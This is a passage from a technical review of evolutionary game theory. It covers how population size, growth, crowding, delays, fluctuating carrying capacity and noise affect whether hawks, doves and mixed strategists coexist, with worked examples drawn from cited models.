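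Selection cannot drive the expected population to zero in this model, because all payoffs are positive and each type can live alone. Selection can do so in the model from *Ecological theatre and the evolutionary game* (Argasinski and Broom, 2012), which replaces the usual payoffs with separate numbers for births and deaths. In its hawk–dove game, the winner of a contest has $W$ offspring, and each hawk in a fight between hawks dies with probability $\delta$ before it can breed. Adults also survive other dangers with probability $s$. The environment has $K$ nest sites, and a newborn survives only if it finds a free one, which happens with probability $1 - N/K$.

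Crowding treats hawks' and doves' offspring alike, but it still changes the game. It reduces the number of surviving offspring that a victory is worth, while a fight remains as deadly as before. If all births come from contests, hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 W(1-N/K)}{\delta\left[\tfrac12 W(1-N/K)+s\right]}.$$

With $W = 5$, $\delta = 0.8$ and $s = 0.99$, this share is about 90% in an almost empty environment and close to zero in a full one. Argasinski and Broom simulated a population that started with 20 birds, a fifth of them hawks, in an environment with 10,000 sites. Hawks became more common while there was space, then declined as the sites filled. The population settled at 9,959 birds, 1.3% of them hawks.

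A higher death rate from other causes reverses this outcome. With $W = 10$ and $s = 0.7$, hawks eliminate the doves and the population settles at 1,400. The same formulas give 9,400 for doves alone, so the winning strategy reduces the population by 85%. As hawks spread, more adults die in fights, which frees nest sites and lets more newborns survive. This makes winning even more valuable, which favours hawks further. If $W$ were 8, doves alone could still maintain 9,250 birds, but hawks would displace them and then die out, because a population of hawks persists here only if $W$ is above 8.6. This would be the evolutionary suicide described earlier for Lu's slow-growing communities, although here crowding acts on newborns.

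The starting number can therefore matter as much as the starting mix. In another of Argasinski and Broom's examples, two populations both began with 5% hawks, so the replicator equation would predict the same outcome for both. One started near its carrying capacity with 9,763 birds and settled at 26% hawks. The other started with 20 birds and ended with only hawks. In a population whose size has adjusted to its mix, the tipping point is 87% hawks. The small population passed that level while nest sites were still plentiful.

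Argasinski and Broom also show a link between cost and benefit that the traditional payoffs leave out. Their model reduces to the classic hawk–dove game, with benefit $W$ and cost $\delta(W+2)$, if there is no crowding and animals die only in fights. Cost rises with benefit because a hawk that dies before breeding also loses the offspring it would have had. If a victory is worth two offspring, for example, each hawk in a fight must have more than a 50% chance of dying for doves to persist. In a later paper, *Interaction rates, vital rates, background fitness and replicator dynamics* (2017), they extend the approach to animals that play several games and find that events outside the contest of interest also affect its outcome.

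### Time spent in contests

In the classic model, everyone finds an opponent immediately and every contest takes equally long. Křivan, Galanthay and Cressman (2018), in *Beyond replicator dynamics*, drop both assumptions. In their model, animals spend part of their time alone, find opponents at a certain rate, and separate when the contest ends. Single animals also gain or lose fitness, for example by feeding or being killed by predators. A strategy's success depends on its payoff per unit of time.

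In their version of the game, a prize is worth $2V$ and each hawk in a fight pays $C$, so the replicator equation still predicts a hawk share of $V/C$. If all contests last one unit of time and single hawks and doves earn $s_H$ and $s_D$, the hawk share at balance is

$$\frac{V}{C} - \frac{(s_D-s_H)\left(\sqrt{4\rho N+1}+1\right)}{2C\rho N},$$

where $\rho$ is the pairing rate. With $V = 1$, $C = 2$, $\rho = 1$, $s_H = -1$ and $s_D = -0.5$, the predicted mix is 50% hawks. The formula gives 49% in a population of 1,000 but 41% in a population of 10. In the smaller population, animals spend more time alone, where doves do better. If single hawks and doves earn the same, the second term vanishes and population size no longer matters.

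Unequal contest times can affect the mix more. A longer fight spreads its cost $C$ over more time, and hawks fighting each other start fewer new fights. Křivan and colleagues calculated the equilibria for 100 animals with a low pairing rate of 0.1, where all contests except those between hawks lasted one unit of time. Once fights between hawks lasted about five to ten units, the only remaining equilibrium was an all-hawk population. With even longer fights, a stable mix returned, but the all-hawk population was also stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

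The time animals spend in contests can also limit population size, even without a shortage of food or space. Křivan and colleagues subtract $V$ from every payoff, which leaves the predicted mix the same but makes the average contest harmful. If single animals reproduce, a small population grows because most of its members are alone. As the population becomes denser, its members spend more time in contests, until the losses from contests cancel the births. Under the classic assumptions, the same payoffs would make the population die out because no animal would ever be alone.

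This balance can disappear if pairs form and separate slowly compared with births and deaths. In one example, doves persist only if pairs form and separate at more than twice a reference speed. This limit disappears if single doves receive a high enough payoff. Křivan and colleagues then add a fixed number of breeding sites, which animals must search for and defend. When animals compete directly for space in this way, doves often die out, however harmful fights between hawks are.

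### Offspring that take time to mature

In all these models, offspring join the population as soon as they are born. *Instant cost and delayed reward* adds the time they need to grow up. A hawk that loses a fight dies immediately, but the winner's offspring start to compete only later, in proportion to the size and mix of the population when they were born. If the number of adults has halved since then, these offspring make up twice as large a fraction of the population as they otherwise would. Adult deaths that affect both strategies equally can therefore change the mix, which they cannot do without a delay.

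The effect of the delay depends on the stage of life at which crowding acts. When crowding killed adults, a delay of 15 units (one unit is the average time between an animal's contests) made the population overshoot its final size and the mix oscillate slightly before both settled. When crowding affected young animals at maturity, the oscillations faded near the balance point. When it reduced the number of offspring at birth, the number that later matured depended on how crowded the population had been when they were born, and the balance point became unstable with a delay of only about 2.5 units. Longer delays produced complicated cycles and, at about 39 units, chaos.

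The population could then swing between about 3 and 11,000 animals. With seasonal deaths added, the share of hawks could also swing from nearly zero to nearly one. For some payoffs, a long delay with crowding at birth kept doves from dying out when they would have done so without the delay. But these equations leave out demographic noise. A real population that repeatedly fell to three animals would probably not survive many cycles, so the lasting oscillations in the equations are weak evidence that either strategy would persist.

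### What happens when few are left

Whether a model predicts persistence or collapse depends largely on whether individuals become safer as the population shrinks. In Huang and colleagues' model they do, because encounters become rare and competition kills fewer of them. Growth then returns to the background rate $r$ whatever the mix, so if $r$ is positive, only chance can destroy the population. Lu's birds don't become safer, because each of them meets another every day even when only a few are left. If their growth rate is too low for the mix, they keep declining. In Argasinski and Broom's model, empty nest sites help the newborns, but hawks still fight just as often, so this may not be enough to prevent collapse.

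In Křivan and colleagues' model, animals in a sparse population are mostly alone, so the population recovers if single animals reproduce faster than they die. If they die faster, the population needs the gains from contests to grow, and it dies out once it falls below a certain size. Ecologists call this dependence on numbers an Allee effect.

The strongest support for the predicted mix comes from models of large populations that grow quickly when sparse. Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks*, simulated two strategies that crowd each other equally, with a capacity parameter of 10,000. The numbers of both strategies fluctuated around their balance point for 10 million steps, or about 800 generations if each step is one birth or death. The variance was proportional to the capacity parameter, so larger populations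 fluctuated less relative to their size. Populations that started with 1,000 of one strategy and 4,000 or 6,000 of the other also reached the balance point.

These simulations were an easy test. Each strategy earned −10 against itself and 1 against the other, and in Wang and colleagues' equations the payoff of 1 exactly cancels the crowding caused by the other strategy. Each strategy's growth therefore depended only on its own numbers. The equations predict about 3,000 individuals of each strategy at the balance point, with a standard deviation of about 30, so extinction was about 100 standard deviations away. Wang and colleagues note that their approximation fails when the capacity is small, which is when chance is most likely to matter.

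An equation can also predict a stable mix at a size where no real population would last. In the example that Křivan and colleagues use to show stable coexistence, the population settles at three hawks and three doves. Both numbers are inversely proportional to the pairing rate, so if that rate were a thousand times lower, the population would settle at 3,000 of each. The equations describe both populations identically except for scale, but a few unlucky deaths could wipe out the smaller one and would hardly affect the larger.

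## Growth from small or lopsided beginnings

When a population grows from a few founders, chance affects its mix of strategies most at the start. If one dove dies in a group of three hawks and three doves, the share of hawks jumps from 50% to 60%, but in a group with 3,000 of each, it hardly moves. As the population grows, random changes in its mix become smaller, while selection on each individual can stay as strong as before. The final mix depends on how far chance has moved the shares by the time selection dominates, and on whether selection then has time to correct them.

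### Growth without selection

In the simplest case, nobody dies and both strategies reproduce equally well. Mathematicians call this process the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, which corresponds to a birth. The first birth moves the share of red balls from 50% to either 33% or 67%. After two births, the urn holds one, two or three red balls out of four, each with probability 1/3. At every later size, all possible numbers of red balls are still equally likely. The share eventually settles at a value that can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%.

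*Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019), a review, explains that a colour that gets ahead doesn't take over, even though it is more likely to be drawn again, because each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before. In an evenly split population of 1,000, one birth changes the shares by only 0.05 percentage points.

With more founders, the final share stays closer to the starting share. If a fraction $x_0$ of $N_0$ founders are hawks, the final share of hawks is $x_0$ on average, with a standard deviation of

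$$\sqrt{\frac{x_0(1-x_0)}{N_0+1}}.$$

When two strategies start in equal numbers, the standard deviation of each one's final share is 29 percentage points with two founders in total, 11 with 20 and 3.5 with 200. Half of the final variance has arisen by the time the population doubles, and 90% by the time it is ten times its original size.

The review describes a test with two strains of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*, which grew about equally well when iron was plentiful. The experimenters started 120 cultures with small random samples from a mixture of the strains. The strains' final shares varied across cultures much as the urn model predicts. Where a culture ended with only one strain, the cause was the founding sample, not chance during growth. In one set of cultures, the average sample had 2.9 cells and one strain made up 32% of the mixture. Random sampling would give about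 45% of the cultures that received any cells a single strain at the start. With an average of 18.4 cells and a 22% share, the figure is less than 2%.

### A game played through births alone

If the two birth rates differ and depend on the current mix, the urn models a game. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) covers two-strategy games of this kind, in which the chance of adding each type depends only on the current shares. In a coexistence game, the mix still moves toward $x^*$, and neither strategy can disappear because nobody dies.

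But the approach can be very slow, because the mix can change only as the population adds members. Suppose hawks and doves give birth at the rates in the earlier example, with $V = 2$, $C = 10$ and a base fitness of 5. Near the predicted 20% hawks, a deviation shrinks roughly as $N^{-0.14}$, so the population must grow about 150-fold to halve it. If the population grows from ten members to a million, about a fifth of a small early deviation remains, even though selection has pushed the mix toward 20% hawks throughout.

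When growth stops, such a deviation can become permanent. In *Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population*, Das Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues (2021) multiply every payoff by $1-N/K$, where $K$ is the carrying capacity, so selection stops when growth does. Cooperators help restore a shared resource, and defectors deplete it. When the resource is plentiful, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, so defection always earns the higher payoff. When it is scarce, the game can be of any type, including a coexistence game. In runs that began with 100 individuals, the starting mix and the starting state of the resource often determined whether the resource survived. With unlimited growth, its survival depended only on the payoffs. The effect of the starting conditions depends on the assumption that selection ends at the carrying capacity. If individuals kept dying and being replaced,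 the mix could continue to change.

Deaths let selection change the mix without growth, but they can also eliminate a strategy or the whole population. Benaïm, Schreiber and Tarrès (2004), in *Generalized Urn Models of Evolutionary Processes*, prove results about a broad class of urns that can lose balls as well as gain them. In one of their examples, two random individuals meet at each step, and each may reproduce or die with probabilities that depend on both strategies. When the population is large, its mix closely follows the replicator equation.

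Their theorem applies to a stable mix at which the population grows on average. If the population can become large with a mix that the replicator equation carries to the stable one, it has a positive probability of growing without limit and converging to the stable mix. Once it has $M$ members and such a starting mix, the probability that this doesn't happen is at most $c/M$ for some constant $c$. The theorem gives no general value for $c$, so we can't tell from it how many members are enough. But the bound falls as $M$ grows, so a population that gets through its dangerous early period is increasingly likely to end at the predicted mix.

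### One mutant among a hundred

Ashcroft, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants*, tested how the speed of growth affects a single mutant in a population of 100. They separated growth from competition so that they could vary one without changing the other. In competition, one individual replaces another under the pairwise-comparison rule, with a selection strength of 0.1. Growth adds individuals without removing any, and both strategies have the same growth rate. The average population size follows

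$$N(t) = 100\,t^{\gamma},$$

starting at time 1. If the exponent $\gamma$ is 0, the size stays at 100. If it is 1, the population grows by 100 in each unit of time. In between, growth is rapid at first and then slows, but never stops.

The mutant's payoff advantage is $0.8-x$, where $x$ is the mutants' share, so the predicted mix is 80% mutants. This is the same game as in the example with 80% hawks above, where a unit of time is one generation. Ashcroft and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations, each until time 20,000. The mutant's descendants could die out, take over the population, or still coexist with the original type at the end.

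As growth became faster, the mutants' chance of dying out fell steadily, while their chance of taking over rose at first and then fell. With no growth or slow growth, every run ended with one type, but with faster growth an increasing fraction of runs kept both.

The growth law gives the population sizes in the table. The last column is a rough estimate of the chance that the mutant's descendants survive the early period when they are few. This estimate is not a result from the paper.

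| growth exponent | size at time 245 | size at time 20,000 | chance of surviving the early period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.3 | about 520 | about 1,950 | 15% |
| 0.5 | about 1,600 | about 14,000 | 23% |
| 0.7 | about 4,700 | about 102,000 | 31% |

Growth helps a lone mutant because it adds births without adding deaths. A mutant wins only about 52% of its competitions, so without growth its line usually dies out within a few generations. With rapid early growth, the mutant is more likely to leave enough descendants for its line to survive a run of losses.

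To take over, the mutants must then get past the predicted mix. Under the replicator equation, they need about 245 units of time to go from 1% of the population to 70%. With an exponent of 0.3, the population has only about 520 members at that point, and it stays below 1,000 until about time 2,150. In a population of 1,000, an 80% mix lasts only about 1,500 generations on average, so chance can often remove the last of the original type. With an exponent of 0.7, the population passes 1,000 at about time 27, long before the mutants are common. By time 720 it has 10,000 members, enough to keep an 80% mix for billions of generations.

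Takeover is therefore most likely at an intermediate growth speed, fast enough to protect the first few mutants but slow enough that the population is still small when they approach 80% of it. By a rough calculation, the probability of takeover peaks at an exponent near 0.3. Ashcroft and colleagues found that the peak is strongest when the predicted mix is close to 100% mutants. If the predicted mix is further from 100%, chance rarely carries the population to fixation, and the peak can disappear. Stronger selection helps the mutants early on but makes it harder for them to get past the predicted mix in a growing population.

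Fast growth can preserve the mix indefinitely because the risk of losing a type keeps falling. It can fall so quickly that the total risk over all future generations stays well below 100%. In a population of fixed size, the risk per generation is constant, so a type is certain to be lost eventually. The simulations fit this explanation. In fast-growing populations, the fraction of runs that had lost a type levelled off below 100%, and the shares in the remaining runs moved closer to the predicted mix.

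Under this growth law, the total risk is finite for any exponent above zero, so even a slowly growing population has some chance of keeping both types forever. That chance can be negligible, however. With an exponent of 0.1, the population would need 10 billion units of time to reach 1,000 members, and almost every run would lose one type long before then.

Real populations eventually stop growing, and the results for populations of fixed size then apply again. The model also leaves out collapse, since its population can never shrink, so it can show whether growth protects the mix of strategies but not whether the founders survive.

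Ashcroft and colleagues also studied a dominance game, in which faster growth made the better strategy more likely to win. In a coordination game, a lone mutant starts below the tipping point, so the replicator equation predicts that it will die out. But its chance of taking over was highest at intermediate growth if selection was weak and the tipping point was low. While the population is small, chance can push the mutants past the tipping point, and growth then makes it harder for chance to push them back. One type always won in the end, unlike in a coexistence game.

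In coordination games, weak selection is known to help a single mutant in a population of fixed size only if the tipping point is below one third. With a growth exponent of 0.5, selection could help the mutant even when the tipping point was slightly above one third.

### Cooperators in small founding groups

In Ashcroft and colleagues' model, the mix has no effect on growth. If one strategy makes its whole group grow faster, early luck can also change the average mix across many groups. In *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations* (2010), Melbinger, Cremer and Frey found this effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where the replicator equation predicts that cooperators decline from the start and eventually disappear.

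The model is based on bacteria that release molecules to collect iron. Any cell nearby can use the iron, but only cooperators produce the molecules, which makes them reproduce about 5% more slowly than defectors in the same group. Cooperators also speed up the whole group's growth and raise its carrying capacity. Growth rate and carrying capacity are both proportional to $1+10x$, where $x$ is the share of cooperators. A group of only defectors can support 100 members, and a group of only cooperators can support 1,100.

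Melbinger and colleagues simulated 10,000 groups for each founding size of 2, 4 or 12 individuals, half of them cooperators. They then measured the share of cooperators among all individuals, pooled across groups. This share rose for a time before it fell, and it rose more when the founding groups were smaller.

The rise comes from differences between groups. Suppose two groups start with two cooperators and two defectors each, and early births and deaths leave one with 75% cooperators and the other with 25%. If each then grew to its carrying capacity with its mix unchanged, the first group would have 850 members and the second 350. Cooperators would make up about 60% of the combined population, although the average of the two groups' shares would still be 50%. Selection lowers the share of cooperators within each group, but it takes time to offset this gain.

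This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The reversal would not appear in a study of one large population or in an average that gave every group equal weight.

Founding size matters because the groups must differ enough at the start. In a longer analysis, Cremer, Melbinger and Frey (2011), in *Evolutionary and Population Dynamics*, find that the cooperators' overall share rises when selection is weaker than approximately

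$$s = \frac{p}{2N_0(1+px_0)},$$

where $p$ measures how much cooperators help growth, $N_0$ is the founding size and $x_0$ is the starting share of cooperators. With the values above ($p = 10$, $x_0 = 0.5$ and $s = 0.05$), this means fewer than about 17 founders. The first paper gave a limit about twice as high for large groups. If only 10% of the founders are cooperators, the newer formula allows up to about 50 founders, because each additional cooperator then makes a larger relative difference to growth.

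The gain is temporary if births and deaths continue once the groups are full. Selection keeps favouring defectors, the cooperators disappear, and groups that had grown toward 600 members shrink to about 100. Cremer and colleagues also simulated bacteria that become dormant when resources run out. Births and deaths then stop, so selection stops too. If this happens while the cooperators' overall share is still above its starting value, the gain becomes permanent. An otherwise temporary gain can also last if the groups repeatedly shrink to a few members and grow again.

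Neither paper tests a coexistence game, but the same mechanism could operate in one. In many versions of the hawk–dove game, groups with more doves grow larger. If many small groups happened to start with different mixes, the share of doves in all the groups combined could temporarily exceed the predicted share. The prediction could still be right within each group.

### When the carrying capacity rises and falls

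Growth stops protecting a mix if the population later shrinks. Food shortages, droughts and antibiotics can make a large population small enough for chance to have a strong effect again. *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of a Population with Randomly Switching Carrying Capacity* (Wienand, Frey and Mobilia, 2017) models such changes with a carrying capacity that switches at random between 50 and 450. Two strains compete for the same food, and one always grows slightly faster. The equation therefore predicts that the slower strain will disappear, unlike in a coexistence game.

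For a population of fixed size $N$ that starts with equal numbers of both strains, their formula for the slower strain's chance of taking over simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{Ns/2}},$$

where $s$ is its disadvantage. If $s = 0.02$, this chance is 38% with 50 individuals, 8% with 250 and 1% with 450. A population that alternates between 50 and 450 therefore gives the slower strain a much better chance than one that stays at the average of 250.

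If the switches are very rare, one strain usually wins before the capacity changes. The slower strain's chance is then the average of 38% and 1%, or about 19%. If the switches are very frequent, the population cannot keep up and stays near 90. This is below the average capacity because the death rate is proportional to $N/K$, so periods of scarcity affect population size more than periods of plenty. At a size of 90, the slower strain wins about 29% of the time. In simulations with a wide range of switching rates, the slower strain's chance of winning was within a few percent of the value Wienand and colleagues calculated.

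Members of the same group later extended the model. In *Dynamics of fluctuating populations in multi-state switching environments* (Mobilia, 2026), one strain still has a constant advantage, but the capacity passes through intermediate levels instead of jumping between two extremes. In two sample runs that began with equal shares, the slower strain died out at about time 35 in one and took over at about time 70 in the other. In *Fixation properties of rock-paper-scissors games in fluctuating populations*, West and Mobilia (2019) studied three strategies that beat each other in a circle. A switching capacity made their chances of winning more equal but did not help them coexist for longer.

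The closest test of a coexistence game is *Coupled Environmental and Demographic Fluctuations Shape the Evolution of Cooperative Antimicrobial Resistance* (Hernández-Navarro, Asker and colleagues, 2023), which models bacteria under constant treatment with an antibiotic. Resistant cells produce an enzyme that breaks down the drug, and making it slows their growth by 10%. When there are enough resistant cells, the enzyme protects all the bacteria, and sensitive cells grow faster than resistant ones. Below that threshold, it protects only the resistant cells, and the drug slows the growth of sensitive cells by 25%. Resistant cells therefore outgrow sensitive cells only when they are below the threshold, so selection keeps their number near it.

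The predicted mix therefore depends on population size. With a threshold of 80, resistant cells should make up 8% of a population of 1,000 but 67% of a population of 120. Hernández-Navarro and colleagues switched the carrying capacity at random between these two sizes. They counted the strains as coexisting for a long time if neither had taken over after a time equal to twice the average population size.

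Long coexistence was likely when the capacity switched very slowly or very quickly, if the population did not spend too much time under scarcity. At intermediate speeds, the resistant cells often died out. When the capacity falls from 1,000 to 120, both strains shrink within a few generations. Selection then favours the resistant cells, but it restores their numbers more slowly. With a threshold of 80, the formulas in the paper predict a low point of about 16 resistant cells, less than two generations after the drop.

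The resistant cells would always recover if chance played no part, as hawks and doves do in the equation for the crash from 990 hawks, but chance gives each drop a small probability of eliminating them. Switching at an intermediate rate is the most dangerous for them because the population has time to grow between drops and then stays small long enough for the resistant cells to reach their low point. If scarcity lasts too long, the sensitive cells are at risk instead, since only about 20 of them should remain with a threshold of 100 and a capacity of 120.

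A larger population would not necessarily protect the resistant cells, even at a constant capacity. Their predicted number stays near the threshold however many sensitive cells there are, so their risk of dying out eventually stops falling as the population grows. In Ashcroft and colleagues' model, by contrast, both types became more numerous as the population grew. A mix is better protected from chance when there are more individuals of the rarer type, which a large total population does not guarantee.

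*Slow spatial migration can help eradicate cooperative antimicrobial resistance in time-varying environments* (2025) extends the model to a grid of groups that exchange members. Strong crashes can also prevent the predicted coexistence in this model, and slow migration between groups can help eliminate resistance.

According to Hernández-Navarro and colleagues, crashes can also eliminate resistance from populations of more than a million cells. This requires the threshold and the lower capacity to be close to the square root of the higher capacity. For example, a population of a million might include about 1,000 resistant cells. If it crashed to slightly more than 1,000 cells in total, the formula predicts that only one or two resistant cells would be left at the low point.

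## Two pure types or one type that mixes

The hawks and doves in the models so far are separate types, so chance can eliminate either one. A population can also reach the predicted mix if every member is a mixer, an individual that plays hawk with probability $x^*$ in each contest. When $x^*$ is one half, a population of 500 hawks and 500 doves behaves the same on average as a population of 1,000 mixers, but only the first can lose all its doves. Under the replicator equation, neither population has an advantage. In a finite population, chance gives mixers an advantage, though a smaller one than some biologists expected.

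### A line of balanced populations

Suppose that $C = 2V$, so that $x^*$ is one half, and that a population contains hawks, doves and mixers in shares $x_H$, $x_D$ and $x_M$. The overall frequency of hawk play is $h = x_H + x_M/2$. Whenever hawks and doves are equally common, $h$ is one half and all three types earn the same, so the shares stay constant under the replicator equation. On a triangular diagram of the three shares, these populations form a straight line from half hawks and half doves to all mixers.

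If hawks outnumber doves, or the reverse, selection brings the population back to the line, but not always to the same point. A mixer's payoff is the average of a hawk's and a dove's, so the quantity $x_H x_D/x_M^2$ stays at its starting value under the replicator equation. That value determines how many mixers the population ends with.

With more types, the population can end up in more ways. *Evolutionary games* (2018) allows many mixing probabilities at once and finds that every mixed strategy present at the start persists indefinitely. Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, call this kind of prediction "degenerate" because it fixes the behaviour of the population but not of its members. They give sex ratios as another example. A population with equal numbers of sons and daughters could consist of mothers who produce both equally, or of some mothers who produce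 only sons and others who produce only daughters.

### Why noise seemed to favour mixers

According to Taylor and colleagues, John Maynard Smith argued in 1988 that a finite hawk–dove population is more likely to evolve a mixed strategy, in which each individual sometimes plays hawk and sometimes dove, than a genetic mixture of pure hawks and pure doves. One reason to expect this is that individuals who mix gain an advantage whenever chance moves the ratio of hawks to doves away from equilibrium.

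Take a population with 100 of each type, and suppose chance changes it to 120 hawks, 80 doves and 100 mixers. Hawks now earn the least and doves the most, with mixers halfway between. Since the low-earning hawks outnumber the high-earning doves, the population's average is below the mixers' payoff. If doves had become too common instead, mixers would also have earned more than the average. Their advantage in either case is

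$$\frac{C}{2}\,(h - x^*)^2,$$

which has the same form as the tie-break in Maynard Smith's test for evolutionary stability. By the time selection has restored the balance, the replicator equation gives about 101.4 mixers and 99.3 each of hawks and doves.

Martins and Vicente (2007), in *The Effect of a Random Drift on Mixed and Pure Strategies*, conclude from this that even a tiny amount of noise eventually drives the pure types to extinction in any coexistence game. Their noise represents environmental changes that affect how payoffs translate into reproduction. In their simulation of a snowdrift game, mixers who cooperate two-thirds of the time start from a single individual and take over.

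This argument leaves out the risk that the mixers die out. Martins and Vicente treat a random change in the number of mixers as harmless because it doesn't alter the ratio of hawks to doves, but in a finite population such a change can remove the last mixer. The random term in their equation vanishes when there are no pure types left, but not when there are no mixers left, so only the pure types can be lost. The average share of pure types also doesn't fall in that equation. The share approaches zero in most populations, but a shrinking minority offset this with shares that rise past 100%, which is impossible.

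Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, had already compared two pure types with one type that mixes in a series of models, ending with simulations of a finite hawk–dove population. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, report that mixers were favoured in these simulations, but that their probability of taking over stayed below one however large the population was.

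Orzack and Hines found that finite population size has effects for and against mixers, and that these are of the same order, so neither can be said to dominate. They therefore used simulations to estimate how often a population ends with a single mixed strategy, and found that this happened much less often than earlier work had reported. The probability depended on population size, the type of competition, and the initial number and distribution of strategies. Noise can still be expected to help mixers, but these results show that it doesn't reliably produce an all-mixer population.

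### A random walk along the line

Nunn and colleagues explain the result mathematically. Their model is a pairwise-comparison process in a population of fixed size $N$.

When $N$ is large, the population changes on two timescales. Chance pushes it off the line of balanced populations, and selection quickly brings it back, usually to a slightly different point. These small shifts add up to a slow movement along the line, mostly random but with a tendency toward the all-mixer end. Eventually the population reaches one of the two ends, where either the mixers have taken over or they have disappeared and left equal numbers of hawks and doves.

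The population reaches an end in a time proportional to $N$. If only hawks and doves are left, their mix lasts for a time that grows exponentially with $N$, as in the exact results for populations of fixed size.

The mixers' chance of taking over approaches a constant as $N$ grows. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why. If payoffs act directly as growth rates, the average squared distance between $h$ and one half is about $1/(CN)$. Putting this into the formula for the mixers' advantage gives

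$$\frac{C}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{CN} = \frac{1}{2N}.$$

A higher cost of fighting makes each imbalance more valuable to mixers but also makes selection correct it sooner, so the cost cancels out. Nunn and colleagues likewise find that the strength of selection doesn't matter in a large population. The mixers' advantage and the variance of the random changes in their share both fall as $1/N$, so doubling the population doubles the time until one side wins without changing the odds.

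By contrast, a strategy with a fixed advantage and a substantial starting share almost always wins in a large population. Mixers have no fixed advantage, because they benefit only from imbalances that arise by chance. This fits Orzack and Hines's finding that selection on strategies can become stronger as a population gets smaller.

Environmental noise does not necessarily shrink as the population grows, so Martins and Vicente's conclusion could hold under other conditions. Nunn and colleagues cite work by Ulf Dieckmann and Johan Metz in which the population evolves to consist entirely of mixers when the payoffs fluctuate.

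### Starting with equal thirds

Suppose hawks, doves and mixers each make up a third of the population. On the line of balanced populations, the dove share $y$ runs from 0, where everyone is a mixer, to one half, where nobody is. Nunn and colleagues find that twice the average change in $y$, divided by the variance of that change, equals $1 - 1/y$. This is negative everywhere on the line, so the dove share tends to fall and the mixers' share to rise.

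The chance of reaching each end then follows from a continuous version of the exact fixation formula. A small step at dove share $z$ changes the chance by an amount proportional to $z e^{-z}$. The chance that mixers take over is the total of these amounts between $y$ and one half, divided by the total for the whole line:

$$\frac{\int_y^{1/2} z e^{-z}\,dz}{\int_0^{1/2} z e^{-z}\,dz} = \frac{G(y)-G(1/2)}{1-G(1/2)}, \qquad G(y) = (1+y)e^{-y}.$$

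If each of the three types starts as a third of the population, $G(1/3)$ is about 0.955 and $G(1/2)$ about 0.910, so the mixers' chance of taking over is about 0.51. Without selection it would be one third, their starting share. Noise and selection together clearly help the mixers, but they still die out almost half the time, even in a population of a billion.

The exact figure may be slightly too low. With the advantage of $1/(2N)$ calculated above, the ratio is $-1/z$ instead of $1 - 1/z$, and the chance simplifies to $1 - 4y^2$, about 0.56 for equal thirds. The flow lines and noise that Nunn and colleagues describe give the same result. The table compares the two formulas.

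| mixers at the start | chance without selection | Nunn and colleagues' formula | $1-4y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 19% |
| 33% | 33% | 51% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 95% | 96% |

Nunn and colleagues report that their formula agrees with simulations of a population of 2,000, with 1,000 runs from each starting mix. That should be enough runs to distinguish 51% from 56%, so the discrepancy is worth rechecking. Both formulas give mixers a slightly better than even chance when the population starts in equal thirds, and neither depends on population size.

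A single mixer in a large population of hawks and doves will probably disappear. By Nunn and colleagues' formula, its chance of taking over is about $1.7/N$, compared with $1/N$ without selection. But a few hawks and doves are far less likely to displace a population of mixers, so Nunn and colleagues expect mixers to dominate in the long run if mutation keeps producing all three types. The near-even odds apply to a single contest between established types.

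### Mixers with the wrong odds

A mutant is unlikely to play hawk with exactly the right probability, so Nunn and colleagues also study other mixed strategies. In one sample run, the predicted mix was 50% hawk play, and the three types played hawk 10%, 30% and 90% of the time. The 30% type was closer to 50% than the 10% type and had a better chance of surviving, but it disappeared. The 10% and 90% types remained, one on each side of the predicted mix.

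If every type plays hawk too rarely, a mutant that plays it slightly more often has an advantage that doesn't shrink with population size. Repeated mutation then brings a large population very close to the balance. But if there are types on both sides of the balance, they can offset each other. For example, if some individuals always play hawk, the rest can play dove more often. Mutants closer to the balance are still favoured, but only weakly compared with chance, even in a large population. Individual strategies can therefore stay far from the balance while the average behaviour matches it.

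Tarnita, Antal and Nowak (2009), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with mixed strategies*, consider mutations that can produce any mixing probability. They assume that selection is very weak, so all strategies are almost equally common over time, and ask which is slightly more common than the rest. For the standard hawk–dove game, their formula implies that this strategy plays hawk with probability

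$$\frac{V}{C} + \frac{m}{2}\left(\frac{V}{C}-\frac12\right),$$

where $m$ is the average number of mutants per generation, as long as the result is between 0 and 1. If mutations are rare, the most common strategy is therefore the mixer that plays hawk with probability $V/C$. With $V = 2$ and $C = 10$, that is 20%. But at more than about 1.3 mutants per generation, the most common strategy is pure dove.

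This supports the expectation that mixers do well, but it doesn't test how they fare against a lasting mix of hawks and doves. In the rare-mutation case, each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears. With stronger selection, hawks and doves can coexist for far longer in a large population.

### The same average from different populations

The frequency of hawk play alone is not enough to distinguish these outcomes. In Nunn and colleagues' model, it stays close to one half whether the mixers are taking over or dying out. Running the simulation longer or with more individuals would make the average more precise but wouldn't show how much of the population each type makes up.

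In *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, simulated populations reached the predicted hawk frequency in most cases. When the predicted frequency was above 90%, however, chance eliminated the doves, and the populations died out because the remaining hawks earned negative payoffs. The matches confirm that the rules produce the right average behaviour, but the same frequency of hawk play can come from a mix of pure hawks and pure doves or from individuals who each play both strategies.

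A population of mixers would not have faced that danger. Their behaviour would vary from one round to the next, but they could not permanently lose the ability to play dove. With $V = 6$ and $C = 6.5$, the predicted frequency of hawk play is about 92%. Mixers who play hawk that often earn about 0.23 per contest on average, while a population of only hawks earns −0.25. Whether a population survives can therefore depend on whether it consists of pure types or mixers, even when the average frequency of hawk play is the same.

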